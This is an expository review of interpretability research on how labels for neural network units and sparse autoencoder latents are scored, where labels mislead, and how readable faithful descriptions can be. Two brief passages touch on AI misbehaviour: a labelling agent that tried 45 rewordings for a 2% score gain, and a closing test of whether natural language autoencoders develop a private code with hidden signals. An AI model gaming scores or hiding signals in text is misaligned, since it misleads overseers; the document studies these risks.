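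The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. If the marks on inactive passages fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 88.0%. Chen found little sign that the language models had used this shortcut, though only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. On passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So labels carry information, but a high score is evidence of this only if it exceeds the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

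### Three sources of labels

People can label units from examples, as the explainer does. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), 12 people named each of 70 dimensions derived from an image classifier. Two experts looked at the highest-scoring images for each dimension and rated about 9% of the dimensions unclear. The researchers then generated new images to maximise particular dimensions, and these seemed to fit the names. This is a useful check because the names were not based on the new images.

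Language models can label units much more cheaply than people can. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from two language models and from a person had similar scores. These labels all describe what activates a unit, but its effect on the model's output may be easier to describe. For example, one unit they found makes a language model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern.

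Labels can instead come from a unit's effect on the output. The quickest method is to multiply the unit's decoder vector by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and list the tokens whose scores rise most. EleutherAI applied this method to a unit that fired on prepositions, punctuation and other unrelated tokens. The list included "her", "she" and "herself", so the unit promotes female pronouns.

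Detection is the wrong test for a label that describes what a unit makes the network write, such as a female pronoun, because the scorer would have to predict when the network is about to write one. Paulo and colleagues instead propose intervention scoring, which compares text the network writes normally with text it writes while researchers alter the unit. A label scores well if a language model assigns it a higher probability after reading the altered text than after reading the normal text. The researchers compare only interventions of equal strength, because any unit would be easy to describe if it forced the network to repeat one word. Units with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some units that look unreadable from their inputs have an effect that can be described.

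### The four FADE measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each label in four ways:

| Measure | Test | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes passages that fit the label. Does the unit fire more on these than on random text? | The label is too imprecise, or wrong |
| Responsiveness | A language model rates real passages by how well they fit the label. Does the unit fire more on those that fit? | The label doesn't match what activates the unit |
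| Purity | In the same real passages, do the strongest activations all fit the label? | The unit also responds to something else |
| Faithfulness | Researchers alter the unit while the network writes. Does more of the text fit the label? | The label doesn't describe the unit's effect |

Clarity and responsiveness both use |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a passage fitting the label activates the unit more strongly than one that doesn't. If P is 0.9, the score is 0.8. Ties must count as half, or a unit that never fired would get a perfect score.

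To measure purity, the researchers rank the passages by activation strength and calculate the average precision. If the only three passages that fit the label are ranked first, second and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 0.75, and purity is their average, 0.92.

The faithfulness formula is

Faithfulness = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of generated texts that fit the label when the unit is set to zero, and R lists the shares for each strength tested. If the share rises from 10% to 40% at the best strength, the score is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. This is a narrow sense of "faithfulness", since it concerns only one unit's effect on the output.

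In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a unit responds to the idiom "under one's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low because sentences about ordinary belts don't activate the unit. Responsiveness and purity are high because the real passages that activate it do contain the word. Purity is therefore low for units with several meanings but can stay high for an over-broad label like this one, unless the sample includes passages about ordinary belts.

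Puri and colleagues also used FADE to compare labels for 1,000 sparse autoencoder latents:

| Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, from activations | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Their own, from activations | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Tokens the unit promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Labels based on outputs did best on the output test and worst on clarity, as expected. The researchers had used FADE to improve their own prompts, which gave their labels an advantage. Faithfulness was low for every source, but the measure misses units that suppress a concept and doesn't test whether the altered text still makes sense.

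### Scoring a unit without a label

A low score can mean either that the label is bad or that the unit is unreadable. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) assess the unit separately, without a label. They call a unit interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if the person can't describe the difference.

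In the researchers' main test, intruder detection, a rater sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. The tokens that activate the latent are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 105 latents from a small language model and averaged 64%, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

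Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, did well and badly on much the same latents as people did, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Fuzzing scores, which require a label, had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores. Detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so they are a poor guide to which units people can recognise.

If people find the intruder easily but the label scores badly, the problem is probably the label or the scorer, and a better label may help. If both results are poor, the inputs may have no visible pattern, and rewriting the label won't help. Such a unit could still have a clear effect on the output, as the one that promotes female pronouns does.

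Intruder detection also has a problem with easy negatives, because the intruder comes from passages that activate other units and is usually about an unrelated subject. A person could spot a recipe among four passages about proposed laws without knowing whether the unit responds to bills, parliaments or politics in general. The random marks may also reveal the intruder. The test can show that a unit has some recognisable pattern, but not that anyone knows how broad that pattern is.

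The method can also be applied to data other than ordinary prose. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to a model of molecular structure, and the labels for 61 of 141 latents scored above chance.

### Human experts against automated labellers

In a 2026 comparison, Parkhamchuk and Payne scored three sets of labels for 27 latents. The first came from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released for their procedure. The second came from a language model agent that could also write test sentences, alter the latent and revise its label. Interpretability researchers wrote the third, using similar tools.

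| Test | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Number of latents with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding test measures whether a label is more similar to passages that activate the unit than to those that don't. Parkhamchuk and Payne summarize the result as 58% for people, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the figure for people is for detection alone, while the other two are averages of all three tests. The gap between people and Delphi is 27 points on detection and 16 points when all three tests are averaged.

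They argue that the experts' labels are better and that the scorer can't apply such careful descriptions. One example strongly supports this. Delphi's label for one unit, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. If the unit was active on half the test passages, Delphi's label must have identified at least 95% of those. The human label covers those passages too, so a scorer that applied it correctly could do much worse only if a large share of the inactive passages contained "thus far" or "to date". This is very unlikely in random text, so the scorer probably misapplied the label.

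Another case, a human label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, fits the argument less well. It scored 30.5% on detection. Random answers should be right about half the time, so a score this low suggests that the label led the scorer to wrong answers or that something went wrong in the test. For a third unit, the experts described its effect, which is to predict words about applications. Their label scored 55% against Delphi's 85.5%, but detection doesn't test claims about a unit's effect.

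Delphi's labels scored high, but when Parkhamchuk and Payne separately reviewed 50 of them, they judged that 19 failed. Seven had the wrong breadth, seven missed that the unit was mainly about output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long. The agent had access to its scores and once tried 45 rewordings of a label for a gain of 2%.

But the claim that the human labels are better is based largely on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose, and the experts wrote their labels to meet those criteria. Paulo and colleagues found no such gap between human and automated labels, so the low scores may come from the style of these particular labels. A fairer test would have people score all three sets on close negatives.

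Parkhamchuk and Payne also see weak evidence that the quality of the units limits how high scores can go. The human results don't support this, since such a limit can't explain why people scored so far below the automated methods. Better evidence is that the best score from any method averaged 91.6% for the five units that fired mostly on a single token, but 76.7% for the five whose activations were most scattered. These scattered units may have no pattern that fits in a sentence, or the scorer may be unable to apply the right sentence. Intruder detection on the same units would help show which explanation is correct.

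## What a label adds and what it can hide

A network computes the same thing whatever people call its units. A label affects only what readers believe about the network, so it can be wrong even when the representation it describes is perfect.

### Swapping the names

Suppose a bank's recurrent network checks card payments one at a time and blocks a card after two foreign payments in a row. Someone has extracted a faithful three-state machine from it.

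| State | Output | Next state after a home payment | Next state after a foreign payment | Original name | Swapped name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | 1 | 2 | Relaxed | Suspicious |
| 2 | Allow | 1 | 3 | Suspicious | Relaxed |
| 3 | Block | 3 | 3 | Locked | Locked |

Swapping the first two names does not change any output or transition. Output fidelity stays the same because it depends only on outputs. Faithfulness also stays the same because moving the network from state 2 to state 1 has the same consequences under either set of names.

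But swapping the names changes the reader's predictions. Someone who knows only that a card is in the state called "Relaxed" and that the next payment is foreign will probably expect the network to allow the payment. With the original names they are right, but with the swapped names the card is in state 2 and the network blocks it. Anyone who looks up the row in the table gets the right answer either way. People rely on names when there are too many rows to look up, which is also when a wrong name is hardest to notice.

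A label is therefore a further claim about a representation, and whether it is true depends on how we read the label. "Suspicious" could mean that the last payment was foreign or that one more foreign payment will block the card, and both are true of state 2. It could also mean that the network has estimated the risk of theft, but then an unusually large payment should matter too, and this machine ignores amounts.

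The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats descriptions of latents as hypotheses. It distinguishes between the claims that a latent predicts sentiment, that researchers can use it to steer sentiment, and that the model itself uses it to determine sentiment. Each claim needs a different test.

### McDermott's warning

The problem is older than modern neural networks. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it did some part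 of understanding.

A latent's index is already a name like G0034. Researchers add a label after seeing what activates the latent, so the label rests on more evidence than a programmer's hopes. We can still apply McDermott's test by removing the label and asking what the remaining evidence supports. Tamkin and colleagues' codes for the states of a known machine do well on this test, because the record of when they fire and the results of swapping them don't depend on their names. But suppose a language model has labelled a latent "deception" after reading 40 passages about liars. Without the label, the evidence shows only that the latent is active on passages about liars, not that the network deceives anyone.

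*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* extends the warning to the names of tests. Benchmarks named for "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" tested only very limited versions of these abilities, but led to headlines about computers reading better than people. In interpretability, Puri and colleagues' "faithfulness" score, for example, is also much narrower than its name suggests.

### The case for labels

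McDermott's remedy would be impractical for everyday use, because people can't reason with thousands of meaningless indices. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a forum post, compares labels to variable names and describes research at Anthropic into how a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers drew a graph of the latents active on this prompt, but the graph made little sense until they gave the latents labels such as "Dallas" and "say a capital" and grouped related ones. The labelled graph suggests that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then finds its capital. A reader can see this only because the labels connect the latents to what the reader knows about Texas.

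Labels also make large collections searchable. Looking through 100,000 latents for the ones that concern superheroes is impractical, but a researcher can search their labels and check the few that come up. The labels don't have to be exactly right for this.

A label also lets us make testable predictions about a unit, which a number such as 2543 does not. If a unit is labeled "years between 2000 and 2003", we can predict that it will be active on "2002" and inactive on "pizza". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain how to test a label.

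However, the prediction is only as precise as the label. Huang and colleagues examined labels that the language model GPT-4 had written for neurons, and over 30% contained the phrase "related to". One label was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should be active on 1995. Another was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. People can resolve such ambiguities by asking each other what they meant, but someone reading a stored label can't. Huang and colleagues therefore think a programming language might be a better medium than English. A formal language would make the predictions clearer, but labels would lose some of their usefulness because readers would have to learn the language.

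### One description, many units

A label can accurately describe a unit without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, which analyses 722 sparse autoencoder latents from two language models. Researchers had labelled the latents by hand, using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents.

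McCann measures how far a label narrows down the choice of latent with the formula

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

where N is the number of latents and nₐ is the number that have label a. If four latents shared two labels equally, the labels would provide 2 − 1 = 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify a latent. In McCann's data, identifying a latent takes 9.50 bits and its label provides 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of these bits, or about a third.

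These figures exaggerate the problem in some ways. McCann pools two models and many layers, but a researcher usually knows which model and layer a latent comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" latents sit in 18 places, so knowing the place leaves about six candidates on average. Also, 13 of the sample's 15 most common labels concern singular and plural forms, and a random selection of latents would probably have more varied labels. (The paper's counts for the two models also add up to more than 722, and the one duplicate it mentions doesn't explain the difference.) But the figures also understate the problem, because McCann counts only identical labels. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" mean almost the same thing but don't count as a collision.

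Latents that share a label cause no problem in a search, because someone looking for plurals wants all the relevant ones. A shared label becomes a problem when a researcher claims that a network uses "the plural-noun latent" to choose a verb. Removing that latent might change nothing because others with the same label have similar effects, and the researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use information about plurals.

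The annotators sometimes knew more than they put in their labels. Their notes on various "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and predicting the word "are". Keeping such notes would be an easy improvement. McCann expects machine-written labels to give different latents the same label even more often, but he hasn't tested this. It isn't obvious, because the human labels averaged only three words, whereas an automated label in the forum post had more than 20 and named a particular online shop.

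McCann also proposes a sensible test, the discrimination score, but hasn't run it. A researcher pairs each latent with others that are active on similar texts, then collects passages that activate only one latent in each pair. A language model judges which passages the label fits better. Suppose one latent responds to plural nouns in algebra and a similar one to plural nouns in cookery. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50%, no better than guessing, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score close to 100%.

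His less demanding alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. A "plural nouns" label with a score of 95% would then get less than 1%, even if it described its latent perfectly. Labellers could also avoid the penalty by changing a word in each label. The number of latents that share a label is useful, but it would be better to report it separately.

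### A label's range across languages

A label can also describe more inputs than those that activate the unit. Most labels don't mention a language, so a reader may assume that a latent labelled "political leaders" responds to political leaders in any language. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this assumption with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple rule converts one alphabet into the other, so a sentence can appear in either script without any change in wording.

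Karne used 300 sentences and the language model Gemma-3-27B. He selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, since such latents probably respond to meaning. He kept those whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic, then checked how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Latents inactive, layer 16 | Latents inactive, layer 53 |
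|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the latents missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as reworded English ones. Part of this gap arises because Karne chose latents that had already responded to English and Russian. The comparison between Serbian's Cyrillic and Latin alphabets doesn't have this problem. In layer 16, the latents responded almost alike to both alphabets, but in layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin.

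The miss rates show that individual latents often failed to activate when the same meaning appeared in another language. The whole set of active latents still overlaps across languages. Karne measured overlap as the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either sentence, and found an average of 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activated 15 latents, this would mean about eight shared latents instead of three or four. The labels were largely accurate for the examples that produced them, and the error is to assume they apply to everything with the same meaning.

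Karne suggests that the pattern follows the training data, since English makes up 40–45% of web pages and Serbian less than 0.3%. This is plausible, but he didn't test it. He recorded only the latents active at the last token of each sentence, so a latent he counted as inactive may have been active earlier in the sentence.

He proposes showing the explainer examples in several languages, or flagging latents that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences, but he hasn't tried either yet. Examples in more languages could produce a more accurate label, such as "political leaders, less reliably in Serbian", but they wouldn't make the latent respond to Serbian.

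### Labels and causal effects

Even a label that predicts perfectly when a unit is active may give a false idea of what the unit does. Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They grouped the labels by concept, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and chose tasks that depend on each one. For locations, the model had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They then tested the neurons with interchange interventions, which should change the answer if the neurons carry the location.

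Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped different shares of them from each ranking. Neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though the effect was somewhat larger for labels about numbers. Neurons whose activity tracked the concept in the test inputs had a much larger effect than both other groups. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the effect.

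The labels in this experiment predicted neither activity nor effects well, although the result is often reduced to the claim that labels predict activity but not effects. Among 300 neurons with some of the highest label scores, neurons were active on only 64% of the examples their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. The activity-based ranking did find neurons that mattered, so the poor labels may be a large part of the problem. The experiment also concerned neurons, which usually mix more information than sparse autoencoder latents do.

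Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, provide a cleaner test of whether activity predicts effects. They show that even a perfect record of a latent's activity can leave its effect unknown. For example, suppose two latents, a and b, always have the same value on natural text, and the output always equals that value. The network might compute the output as a, as b, or as any mixture of the form

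output = c·a + (1 − c)·b

All of these fit the record equally well. But if both latents are 1 and a researcher sets a to 0, the output changes by −c, which could be any number. So the researcher can't infer the size or even the direction of the effect from the record.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", giving "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that used only activity and outputs ranked 39 latents by their importance for the task. Removing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. When they used the gradient to predict the effect of removing a single latent, they got the direction right in 91–97% of cases where there was any effect, compared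 with 17–35% for a linear prediction from activity. The linear method used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that are never active there, which may explain part of its low score.

Guo and colleagues tested rankings, not labels, but an explainer given only passages and activation strengths has the same kind of evidence. Their method is a practical way to find latents worth intervening on, but it doesn't describe what those latents do, and one measured effect may not be enough to write a description. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary between inputs and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. A label such as "promotes female pronouns" therefore needs testing in many contexts.

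Longer descriptions don't avoid the problem. Natural language autoencoders use one copy of a language model to turn a hidden state into text and another to turn the text back into a hidden state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successful reconstruction proves only that the text has enough information to rebuild the state, not that it describes what the state does. In the bank example, if the first copy always wrote "Relaxed" for state 2 and the second always turned "Relaxed" back into state 2, the reconstruction would be perfect but the label would still mislead the reader.

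### Labels imposed in training

Instead of finding labels for units afterwards, engineers can choose the labels first and train units to match them. A concept bottleneck model does this in two parts. The first part predicts named concepts from the input, such as whether a bird has black wings, and the second predicts the answer, such as the species, from those concepts alone. When the two parts train together, the loss is typically

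L = L_task + λ Σ L_concept

where L_task penalises wrong answers, L_concept penalises wrong values for each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

This design gives each label a clear standard, and the model has to compute its final answer from the labelled units. But a unit can carry information that its label doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings and share every other concept in the model. If the concepts carried only what their names suggest, the second part could only guess between the species. But the first part can output 0.99 for "black wings" on one species and 0.90 on the other. Both values round to "yes", so the concept's accuracy is 100%, but the second part can tell the species apart by checking whether the value is above 0.95.

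Training with the usual logarithmic loss rewards this leakage. Lowering the value from 0.99 to 0.90 on half the images raises the average concept loss by about 0.05, but distinguishing the species can reduce the task loss by up to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If λ is 1, leakage can therefore lower the total loss. Van den Oord and colleagues had a similar problem when their decoder learned to undo softened quantization.

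Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part closes this channel, which is an advantage of discrete units. But the rounded values can leak information too. Suppose the model has 100 concepts, and the first part always gives the wrong value for one of them on one of the two species. The second part can again tell the species apart, while average concept accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Reporting accuracy for each concept separately would expose this.

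A more direct check is to replace the predicted concepts with their true values. In the example, both species would then have the same concepts, and accuracy would fall to 50%. A large drop is evidence that the second part was using more than the named concepts. Passing the check still doesn't prove that a unit has the right meaning. If every black-winged bird in the data appeared over water, a unit that detected water would have perfect concept accuracy. Discovering the error would require pictures of black-winged birds on land.

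### Testing what labels do for readers

The most direct way to measure what labels add would be to give three groups of people the same representation. One group would see accurate labels, another only index numbers, and the third the same labels attached to the wrong units. All three groups would predict the network's outputs, including on inputs where the network makes mistakes.

The user studies by Ross, Ramaswamy and their colleagues come close to testing whether displaying a unit's name helps people, but they vary other things as well. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants predicted slightly better with named concepts than with example images, but the interface's running totals may explain the difference. Ross and colleagues found that a discrete unit helped more when training had tied it to digit labels, but they compared different models, so this isn't evidence that displaying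 the name helps.

Poché and colleagues did hide names, but they hid class names from language models rather than unit names from people. The models succeeded without explanations, which shows why the group with index numbers matters. People might also use a label as a hint about the task and learn nothing about the network.

The group with swapped labels would show how much harm a wrong label does. They may be no better at noticing the errors than Baer and colleagues' participants were at noticing misleading highlights.

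## Whether faithfulness must cost readability

Accurate labels don't help much if the representation they describe is too large for anyone to follow. One argument concludes that this is unavoidable for capable networks:

1. A faithful representation keeps every distinction that the network uses.
2. A capable network uses a huge number of distinctions, and people have no concept for some of them.
3. A person can hold only a few distinctions in mind at once.
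4. A faithful representation of a capable network is therefore more than a person can read.

The conclusion follows if we take the premises literally, but each of them is stronger than the evidence supports.

### What shorter rule lists lose

A faithful description can leave out some distinctions. Under causal abstraction, a coarse description can be faithful at its own level, as the two-state parity machine is. But what it can safely leave out depends on what the reader wants to know. For example, a description of a network's usual behaviour may omit the detail that explains a rare mistake.

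Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured what happens when a complete description gets shorter. Their method turns a small network into a list of rules. In their illustration, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). After some simplification, its two hidden neurons compute

n₁ = max(0, 3r + s − 3)

n₂ = max(0, r + s − 1)

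where r is 1 for a red tomato and s is 1 for a medium or big one. The network answers "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. Both neurons output 1 for a red tomato that isn't small, and 0 for every other tomato. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big. The method does this for every neuron in turn, dividing the inputs into groups on which the neuron's output is a simple sum, so it doesn't need to approximate anything.

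They applied it to networks with nine hidden neurons, trained on four yes-or-no tasks. The complete rule lists always gave the same answer as the network. The researchers then shortened the lists by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example. An input that no remaining rule covers gets the answer "no".

| Task | Rules in complete list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity on the network's errors |
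|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Lal and Mithal also ranked the rules by how many training examples each one covers, and plotted fidelity against the share of rules kept. With no rules, every answer is "no", and with all of them, the list always matches the network. Adding a rule never lowers fidelity, because every rule is correct. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. This is clearest for Adult Income, where 4% of the rules give 99.2% fidelity and the other 12,249 add less than one point. For Cars, however, the last 19 rules add 5.5 points.

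The last column of the table suggests that pruning the lists is not as safe as they conclude. When there are only two possible answers, a short list that disagrees with the network on one of the network's errors must be correct, so the disagreement raises the list's accuracy but lowers its fidelity. On Contraception, the short list was slightly more accurate than the network (65.4% against 64.7%). On Nursery, removing 38 of 280 rules hardly affected overall fidelity, but the short list reproduced only about half of the network's errors. The percentages of errors reproduced probably represent just 17 of 32 for Nursery and 7 of 13 for Cars, so they are imprecise. Still, someone using the short list to find out why the network makes mistakes would often find that the list does not make them.

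The lists are also weak evidence about readability, because Lal and Mithal counted rules and didn't ask anyone to read them. Some of the length comes from the format, which requires every rule to mention the features in a fixed order. A simple rule about the last of three on-off features therefore becomes four rules, one for each combination of the first two. The Adult Income network has about 280 weights and biases but 12,802 rules, so the length of an exact description depends on the language it uses as well as on the network. The rules also leave out the hidden neurons, so the rule counts show how many rules it takes to reproduce the network's outputs, not how long a faithful description of its internal steps would be.

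### When the smallest model is the hardest to read

The argument also assumes that fewer parts make a description easier to read. The minimized Pong machines were a counterexample, and *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt it. The paper studies simulated worlds for testing AI agents. An agent can observe only the outcomes of its actions, so it can't distinguish two simulations that give the same outcome probabilities for every sequence of actions. The designer can therefore choose whichever simulation is most convenient. The paper proves that merging simulated states that behave identically never changes what the agent can observe, so this is another case where a coarser description loses nothing that matters for its purpose.

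But merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. Suppose an agent chooses which of two lamps to light and can then check one lamp once. An ordinary model needs four states to record the agent's choice.

| State | Chance of seeing light in lamp 1 | Chance of seeing light in lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lit | 0 | 0 |
| Only lamp 1 lit | 1 | 0 |
| Only lamp 2 lit | 0 | 1 |
| Both lit | 1 | 1 |

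No two states behave alike, so the designer can't merge any of them. However, the last row equals the second row plus the third minus the first. A model that allows negative weights can therefore drop the "both lit" state and represent it with a weight of 1 on "only lamp 1", 1 on "only lamp 2" and −1 on "neither". The model still correctly predicts what the agent will see.

Rosas and colleagues show that models with weights that can be negative can always be reduced to the smallest possible number of states, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary models. But a probability of −1 has no ordinary meaning, so nobody can say which state the world is in, and a simulation can't pick its next state at random from these weights. The researchers call such models highly uninterpretable. That judgement is reasonable, but their proof is about the number of states, not how well people can read them.

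They also prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest model whose states contain information only from the past. It gives two histories the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. They recommend it for studying what an agent can learn. For tracing the causes of a bad outcome, they recommend a model that can run backwards, which is possible only under certain conditions. They conclude that no world model is best for every purpose.

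These results are about models of an agent's environment, not the agent's hidden states. The exact models in the comparison all reproduce the outcomes perfectly, so the conflict is between readability and the smallest possible size. A designer who wants a readable model can keep the four lamp states without losing any accuracy.

### Training networks to use fewer distinctions

The number of distinctions a network uses depends on its training as well as its task. Training a concept bottleneck model pushes the network towards familiar concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead reduced the number of connections by training transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed parts of the model until only a minimal circuit remained.

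These circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell sharply, so the model depended on the circuit. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, which is the same tradeoff between size and accuracy as in the rule lists.

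Comparing models with a similar loss doesn't show how much more training a sparse model needs to reach that loss. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), says that the sparse models keep "some" language modelling ability, but not that they match the best ordinary models. It finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse transformers, far more than in ordinary ones. But the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, and a reader who understands each weight may still be unable to say how they work together, which was also a problem with the 2,000-line Transformer Programs.

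A sparse model is also a different network from the one people already use. Gao and colleagues partly address this by training a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, using linear maps called bridges to translate between their hidden states. A network that combines layers from both models still works, which is better evidence that the models match than similar outputs would be.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues make a different but easily confused claim, that people often don't have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model, especially when the data consist of features that already mean something, such as age or income. A short decision tree is its own description, so the question of whether the description is faithful doesn't arise. If Rudin is right, we can often avoid the problem by using such a model instead of a neural network, but this doesn't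 make an existing network easier to read.

Lal and Mithal's results are relevant to her claim because they also trained ordinary decision trees on their four tasks. The trees were 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the networks. This loss is small, and a more thorough search for a good tree might reduce it. But nobody has a decision tree that writes fluent English, so we can't yet avoid the problem this way for language models.

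### Hidden states described in words

Most of the methods in earlier sections produce symbols first and look for their meanings afterwards. A natural language autoencoder uses symbols that already have meanings, because its latent code is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbalizer, the copy of the model that writes the text, receives the hidden state in place of a word, and the reconstructor, a shortened copy, turns the text back into a hidden state. Training has two stages:

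1. Another language model reads snippets of text and describes what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden states from the descriptions.
2. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes it favour those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from them. A penalty stops the verbalizer from moving too far from its original writing style.

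The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the hidden state, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average hidden state and E is the average over many examples. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. So even at the end of training, 20–40% of the variation was missing from the reconstructions.

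Reconstruction does not require readable text. When the researchers skipped the first stage in early experiments, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. With the first stage, the text remained readable, but its quality declined steadily during training. This is close to a direct measurement of the trade-off, because the descriptions became better at identifying hidden states as their English got worse. But in informal experiments, changing the reward formula reduced the trade-off, giving much better writing at the same FVE.

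*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that better reconstruction can make the text less useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions contained particular information. All their scores improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique for a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written. They suspect that the verbalizer drops information that matters to people but contributes little to reconstruction.

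### Whether the words keep their meaning

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which would be unlikely if it depended on the exact wording.

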